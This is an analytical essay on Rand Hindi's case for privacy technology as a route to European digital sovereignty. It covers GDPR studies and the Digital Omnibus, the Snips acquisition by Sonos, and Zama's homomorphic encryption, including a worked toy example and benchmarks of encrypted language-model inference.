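Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 websites and their outside suppliers of services such as advertising and audience measurement. Shortly after the GDPR took effect, the websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%. Suppliers owned by Google and Facebook increased their relative share. Websites apparently dropped smaller suppliers and kept the best-known ones. The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, but they persisted among advertising suppliers.

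The effect on newcomers looks worse. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019 for *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They attribute the disappearance of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR, and new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Google was also tightening its rules for developers in this period, which may explain some of the losses. The fall in new apps matters more for Hindi's argument, because nobody knows in advance which app will become a serious competitor.

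*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, by Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), is more relevant to AI. It uses records from a large cloud provider to compare European companies with similar American ones before and after the law. The European companies ended up storing 26% less data and processing 15% less. The researchers estimate that the GDPR had the same effect as a 20% rise in the cost of data. The 2017 working group had wanted French companies to treat data as an essential resource for AI, and the GDPR made that resource more expensive. A privacy advocate could still fairly call the reductions a success, as the law is supposed to stop companies from hoarding data.

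None of these studies measures competition in AI, and two of them cover little more than the law's first year. They also test the GDPR as it is, with its weak right to portability, rather than the stronger law Hindi described. Full portability might have helped challengers. Still, the findings of each study count against his prediction, and the rise in concentration favoured two of the companies whose monopolies he wanted to break.

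### The digital omnibus

The EU is now considering whether to loosen the GDPR. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends many digital laws. The Commission estimates that it would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). One of its two parts, which mainly delays parts of the AI Act, became law in July 2026. The other would change the GDPR and is still under negotiation.

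The Commission wanted a new Article 88c to confirm that companies can develop and run AI systems on the basis of legitimate interest. It also wanted to tolerate leftover sensitive data, such as a stray mention of someone's illness, in training sets. Its most disputed proposal would change the definition of personal data so that information would not count as personal for a company that cannot reasonably identify the person it describes. For example, a hospital might replace patients' names with codes, keep the key, and send the records to an AI company. The records would remain personal data for the hospital but might not be for the AI company, which could then use them without following the GDPR.

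The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced it as a simplification. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they kept the existing definition of personal data. The EU's data-protection authorities had also opposed changing it. Keeping the definition may matter less than it seems, because the Commission based its proposed wording on a Court of Justice ruling of September 2025 that still stands. The court held that coded data are not always personal data for everyone.

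The member states largely accepted the Commission's approach to AI training. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, writes that companies could train on personal data without consent if they have a legitimate interest, and that people would have a right to object. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Germany complained, among other things, that the Commission had not first assessed the effects of its changes.

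Privacy campaigners object strongly. Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer whose lawsuits brought down the Privacy Shield and the agreement before it, warned in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) that everything people have entered into digital systems "becomes fair game for AI corporations to use". His organisation, noyb, called the member states' decision "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). The decision is only a negotiating position, however, and the European Parliament has yet to adopt its own.

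Parliament was due to adopt its position in February 2027, but this may slip. According to *Digital Omnibus*, published on 7 December 2026 by the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv, Parliament has paused its negotiations because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, is split. The two institutions can start negotiating with each other only when Parliament has a position, and the GDPR's existing rules continue to apply until they finish.

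Hindi's article came out nine months before the GDPR applied, so it doesn't show what he thinks of these changes. By the logic of his argument, they would give some territory back. A French start-up would spend less on lawyers, but Meta and Google would get the same freedom, and they hold far more data about Europeans. The change would also not improve portability, because Article 20 does not cover data that a company uses on the basis of legitimate interest. People could still export their posts from a social network, which holds them under a contract, but they could not use Article 20 to move the same posts out of the training set of an AI company that had copied them from the web.

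## The argument that privacy technology can make Europe competitive

Hindi built two companies, Snips and Zama, on the idea that software can be useful without its maker seeing people's data. If he is right, a European company could compete with Google or Amazon without first collecting as much data as they have. Snips and Zama both produced technology that works, but an American company bought Snips, and Zama has almost no customers in the EU. By 2026 Hindi no longer thought that businesses would buy AI because it protected privacy.

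### Privacy as a selling point

Hindi set out his case in a 2016 Wamda interview, *What I know about privacy and AI*. To find a good Japanese restaurant near your hotel, an AI assistant has to know where the hotel is, so it needs your emails and probably your calendar, messages and location too. A company that kept all this on its servers would become "the prime target for every hacker and government on the planet".

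Hindi denies that people have to choose between AI and privacy. He thinks the big companies say so because their business models depend on access to data. He proposes running as much of the software as possible on the user's own device, so that a thief who wants the data of a hundred million people has to break into a hundred million phones. When a remote computer has to do the work, he proposes that it compute on encrypted data. He adds that "privacy pays", because it builds trust and people will spend money on it.

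By July 2017 Hindi was also using the law as an argument. Schenker (2017), in *Startup Of The Week*, quotes a blog post in which he wrote that any company selling in Europe, whether American, European or Chinese, would have to build privacy into its products. He called Snips the only voice platform that could guarantee compliance with the GDPR. This was a sales pitch as much as a legal opinion, since the GDPR allows cloud processing and doesn't always require consent. Hindi sells the kind of technology he recommends. He ran Snips, runs Zama and has invested in more than thirty companies in privacy, AI and other fields, according to WeAreMinds' *Rand Hindi*.

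Hindi says that private AI is possible, that European law demands it and that customers will pay for it. He does not say in either text that Europe should build its technology industry on it. His remark about reclaiming digital territory, a month later, was about the GDPR. Turning his case into a strategy for Europe requires a premise he does not supply, that European companies would be better at privacy than American ones or would at least achieve it first.

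That premise is weak because privacy no longer sets a French company apart if the law forces Google to offer it too. Large companies can also copy the technology. Apple moved Siri's speech recognition onto the iPhone in 2021, and it can spread the cost over far more devices than Snips ever reached.

### How Snips kept speech on the device

Snips designed its assistant for very cheap hardware. *Snips Voice Platform* (Coucke, Saade and colleagues, 2018) describes a version for the Raspberry Pi 3, a hobbyist's computer with one gigabyte of memory. When someone says "turn on the lights in the kitchen", the recording stays in the house. An acoustic model estimates which speech sounds it contains, a language model works out the most likely words, and another component extracts the intention (switch on a light) and the details (the kitchen).

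The best speech recognition of the time combined several neural networks, each with hundreds of millions of weights. Snips chose an acoustic model with 2.6 million weights, which took up 10 megabytes. In a test on audiobooks, it got 7.6% of the words wrong in clear recordings and 19.6% in difficult ones, compared with 4.8% and 11.5% for a standard research system.

The engineers made up for this by limiting what each assistant had to understand. An assistant for lights and heating has to tell "kitchen" from "bedroom" but doesn't need to recognise composers' names, so it has far fewer words to confuse. Saade, Coucke and Caulier (2018) reported in *Spoken Language Understanding on the Edge* that the system performed as well as commercial cloud services, though all three worked for Snips.

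Snips trained its acoustic models without recordings of its own users, as Hindi had promised. It still needed hundreds to thousands of hours of speech from public and commercial sources, and it simulated thousands of rooms to imitate the noise and echoes of real homes.

He was therefore right that users do not have to give up privacy to use simple voice commands. His restaurant example is harder to handle privately. A phone can find the hotel in the user's emails by itself, but it has to get the list of restaurants from someone else, who then learns roughly where the user is staying.

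On-device processing also protects people better than a company's promise does, because the company can't misuse or hand over a recording it never received. Users still have to trust that the software does what its maker says. Publishing the code helps, and by 2018 Snips had published the part that interprets commands and planned to release the rest.

### The sale to Sonos

Snips mainly sold to manufacturers that didn't want Google or Amazon to come between them and their customers, the danger Hindi's 2017 working group had called platformisation. Renault-Nissan was a customer. Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, took part in Snips's $13 million funding round in June 2017. IEEE Transmitter (2017) reported that Snips ultimately hoped larger manufacturers would build its software into their own assistants. A year later, the company also planned its own smart speaker and a sale of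 digital tokens, according to *Rand Hindi CEO of Snips Talks Independent Voice Assistants*.

In November 2019 the American speaker company Sonos bought Snips for $37.5 million in cash. That was about twice the $18.5 million investors had reportedly put in, but a quarter less than Snips's 2017 valuation, according to *Sonos Acquires Snips for $37.5 Million* (2019). The price suggests that privacy had not brought Snips the market Hindi expected.

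Sonos had no plans to challenge the American platforms. Its chief executive, Patrick Spence, told shareholders that it would leave "ask anything" assistants to big tech and use Snips for music and speaker control. Engadget's *Sonos buys an AI startup to improve voice control for its speakers* (2019) said the software was designed to work alongside Alexa and Google Assistant. Snips had about fifty employees, according to VentureBeat's *Sonos acquires privacy-conscious AI startup Snips for $37.5 million* (2019). The team became a separate unit inside Sonos and built Sonos Voice Control. ABI Research's *Sonos Bets on Loosening Amazon and Google’s Smart Home Voice Control Grip* reports that Sonos Voice Control was available in English first, with French to follow.

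Sonos Voice Control also processes speech on the device, so its users kept individual control of their data after the sale. But Europe lost some technological independence, because an American company now decides what the team builds and who can use it. Privacy by design does not prevent takeovers, and a state-owned bank's stake in Snips did not prevent this one. Keeping Snips French would have required a European buyer, more patient investors, or a government willing to block the sale of a fifty-person company.

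### Adding two encrypted numbers

Hindi founded Zama in 2020 with the cryptographer Pascal Paillier to work on the other half of his 2016 proposal, computing on encrypted data. Cryptographers first imagined this in the late 1970s. In 2009, Craig Gentry found the first method that works for any calculation, but it was too slow to use, according to *The keys to decipher cryptography* (Azraoui, 2025), a report for the French data-protection authority.

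A toy example shows the principle. The secret key is 7, and all numbers wrap round at 1024, as hours do at 12 on a clock. To encrypt a number, the user picks a random number and multiplies it by the key. The user then adds the message multiplied by 128, plus a small random error called noise. The encrypted message is a pair made up of the random number and the total:

- To encrypt 2 with the random number 100 and noise of 3, the user calculates 100 × 7 + 2 × 128 + 3 = 959. The pair is (100, 959).
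- To encrypt 3 with the random number 50 and noise of −2, the user calculates 50 × 7 + 3 × 128 − 2 = 732. The pair is (50, 732).

The user sends both pairs to a server, which adds them. The first numbers add up to 150. The second add up to 1691, which wraps round to 667, so the server returns (150, 667) without receiving the 2, the 3 or the key. The user subtracts 150 × 7 from 667, which gives −383, or 641 after wrapping round. Dividing 641 by 128 gives just over 5, which rounds to 5, the correct answer.

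Without the noise, anyone who knew what a few of the pairs meant could work out the key with simple algebra. Real systems also use keys made of hundreds of numbers or more, because a single small number like 7 is easy to guess.

But noise builds up, and rounding removes it only while it stays below 64, half of 128. If the server adds 22 encrypted zeros that each have noise of 3, the total noise is 66 and the answer rounds to 1 instead of 0. Multiplication is worse, because it multiplies the noise in each number by the other number.

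The server therefore has to refresh the data before the noise gets too large, a step called bootstrapping. The user gives the server an encrypted copy of the key, and the server runs the decryption procedure while everything stays encrypted. This produces a new encryption of the same number with less noise. Bootstrapping is slow because the server has to run a whole decryption as an encrypted calculation before it can continue the original one. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) measured 0.37 seconds for one refresh on an Nvidia H100, a powerful AI chip, which is roughly a thousand times as long as a multiplication. In the scheme they use, each multiplication uses up part of a fixed allowance, and refreshing restores it.

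### A court order for unreadable data

This encryption helps data sovereignty the most. According to Souveraine Tech's *Thierry Leblond*, the CLOUD Act of 2018 gives US courts access to data that American companies host, wherever it is stored. If a French hospital encrypts the records it keeps on Amazon's servers in Paris and holds the key itself, an American court can order Amazon to hand over the records but will get only unreadable data.

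Ordinary encryption already achieves this for stored data. But to analyse the records for the hospital, Amazon's computers normally have to decrypt them first, and Amazon could then copy them. Homomorphic encryption lets the computers analyse the records while they stay encrypted.

It also means the hospital no longer has to trust the server's chipmaker with its secrets. An American processor might have a hidden flaw that leaks whatever it handles, but here it would leak only encrypted data. Someone could still store the data and try to break the encryption years later. Azraoui notes that homomorphic encryption uses the same kind of mathematics as three of the first four algorithms the US standards agency selected to resist quantum computers, so it should resist such an attack fairly well.

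This argument depends on who holds the decryption key. In Zama's system for blockchains, thirteen companies each hold a fragment, and two-thirds of them have to take part in any decryption. In Bankless' *The Holy Grail of Crypto Privacy* (2025), the interviewer asked Hindi what would happen if a government forced them to decrypt. Hindi answered that one government would find it hard to coerce companies spread over the United States, Europe and Asia, and that the companies must also keep their fragments inside protected hardware. According to the Amazon Web Services customer story *Zama makes large-scale homomorphic encryption operational*, that hardware includes Amazon's own secure enclaves. Spreading the companies over three continents gives less protection against government coercion if they all rely on one American supplier.

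Encryption also can't make a foreign company keep serving its customers. If the US government ordered Amazon to close the hospital's account, the hospital would lose its service even if Amazon couldn't read its records. Zama runs its heaviest calculations on Amazon's servers, with processors from the American company AMD. European providers have less than a fifth of their home cloud market, according to TechRadar's *The companies that will not respond will not align with those requirements*. Encrypted computing would increase demand for computing power, which Europe already lacks.

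Encryption also doesn't give Europe its own AI models. In the usual design, the server holds the model in readable form and only the user's data are encrypted. A French company that wants to send encrypted questions to a proprietary OpenAI model therefore needs OpenAI to offer that service. Clifford Chance's *Deconstructing and achieving digital sovereignty for Europe* (2026) criticizes the use of "sovereignty" for everything from privacy and cybersecurity to industrial competitiveness. Homomorphic encryption protects privacy well but does little for competitiveness unless European companies can sell it.

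### What an encrypted answer costs

Language models can now run under this encryption, but very slowly. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. One H100 chip took 94.5 seconds to process a prompt of 128 tokens, or about a hundred words, and eight took 25.3 seconds. Without encryption, one chip does this in a small fraction of a second. Processing times are falling quickly, though. Two months earlier, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported 366.4 seconds on one H100 for the same model and prompt length.

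These times cover only processing the prompt. A model generates an answer one token at a time, adding each token to the text and running again. In most systems, the user's computer has to decrypt the result, choose the token and send it back encrypted each time. Kanpak and Unat moved the whole process to the server, so the user can go offline until the answer is ready. With GPT-2 small, a tiny OpenAI model from 2019, the prompt took 4,630 seconds and each further token took 544, so an answer of 100 tokens would take about 16 hours. Each token required 1,072 refreshes, which took roughly 395 of the 544 seconds. For Llama-3-8B, they project about 26 minutes of refreshing per token, even with a short text.

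Simpler tasks are more realistic. AWS suggests medical data analysis as a use for Zama's machine-learning software, and a hospital could plausibly estimate a patient's risk from a few dozen encrypted measurements. The hospital would have to trust the server to calculate correctly, though. Fan and colleagues assume that the server follows the procedure, and Azraoui lists ways of checking the result as a subject for further research.

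A European organisation can get similar privacy for a chatbot much more cheaply by running an open-weight model on its own computers. Homomorphic encryption is worth its cost mainly when an organisation has to use someone else's computers and can't trust the owner with its data.

### From AI to blockchain

A Zama engineer told TechRound, a British start-up news site, that the company had mostly targeted AI before ChatGPT came out, but that encrypting large language models took too much computing power. Zama turned to blockchains, the shared public ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. When it announced a £62.3 million funding round, Hindi told Maddyness, another start-up publication, that the technology was ready for blockchains but not yet fast enough for AI or the cloud.

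Blockchain payments are much easier to encrypt than language models, which perform billions of multiplications for every token. For a payment, the software only has to check that the sender has enough money, subtract the amount from one balance and add it to another. In the Bankless interview, Hindi said an encrypted transfer took about 20 milliseconds. The need for privacy is also more obvious, because anyone can see the balances and payments on a public blockchain such as Ethereum.

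The change of market worked commercially. By July 2025 investors valued Zama at a billion dollars, and Hindi said in BeInCrypto's *Zama CEO Rand Hindi* that nine out of ten blockchain projects using fully homomorphic encryption relied on its technology. If that is accurate, Zama has come closer than his other company to the indispensable position that Shamir and Negele recommend for Europe, though its market is far smaller than ASML's.

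Hindi hasn't given up on AI, which he told Maddyness would probably provide most of Zama's revenue in ten years' time. But he has changed his mind about demand for privacy. In 2016 he said people would pay for it, whereas in December 2025 he told Bankless that "nobody really cares about privacy" in most of life. He pointed out that nobody had asked for encrypted text messages either, yet people switched once they could have the same service in private. By this reasoning, people will choose a private service when it is as good as the alternative, which is true of encrypted messaging but not of encrypted language models.

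Hindi was blunter in a May 2026 interview with The Big Whale, *The agentic boom is the product manager's revenge on the developer*. He said companies send their prompts to Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, "without a second thought". Zama's staff use Claude too, under a contract that forbids Anthropic to train on the company's data. Hindi had once wanted data to be protected by design because promises couldn't protect it, but he now considers a contractual promise good enough for his own business. He names theft from Anthropic's servers as the only remaining risk. He doesn't mention that an American court could order Anthropic to hand over data, which a contract can't prevent and which is a main reason for European governments to care about sovereignty.

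In the same interview, Hindi said that almost none of Zama's business was European. About 95% of its blockchain clients were in the United States, Asia and Switzerland, which he blamed on European institutions that don't want blockchain to succeed. He conceded that Europe might have a slightly stronger strategic case in AI, but added, "I've never seen a company use an inferior product because it's European." He said companies have to use the best tools to compete, and those are mostly American.

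This is the closest he comes to discussing privacy technology as a strategy for Europe, and he is sceptical. His point is strongest for private companies, which have little reason to pay for Europe's independence. A government does, and it could require encrypted processing for hospital or tax records even where ordinary cloud services are cheaper. That would give companies like Zama the European customers they lack, but at current speeds the requirement could cover only simple calculations, not the general AI models Europe depends on most.
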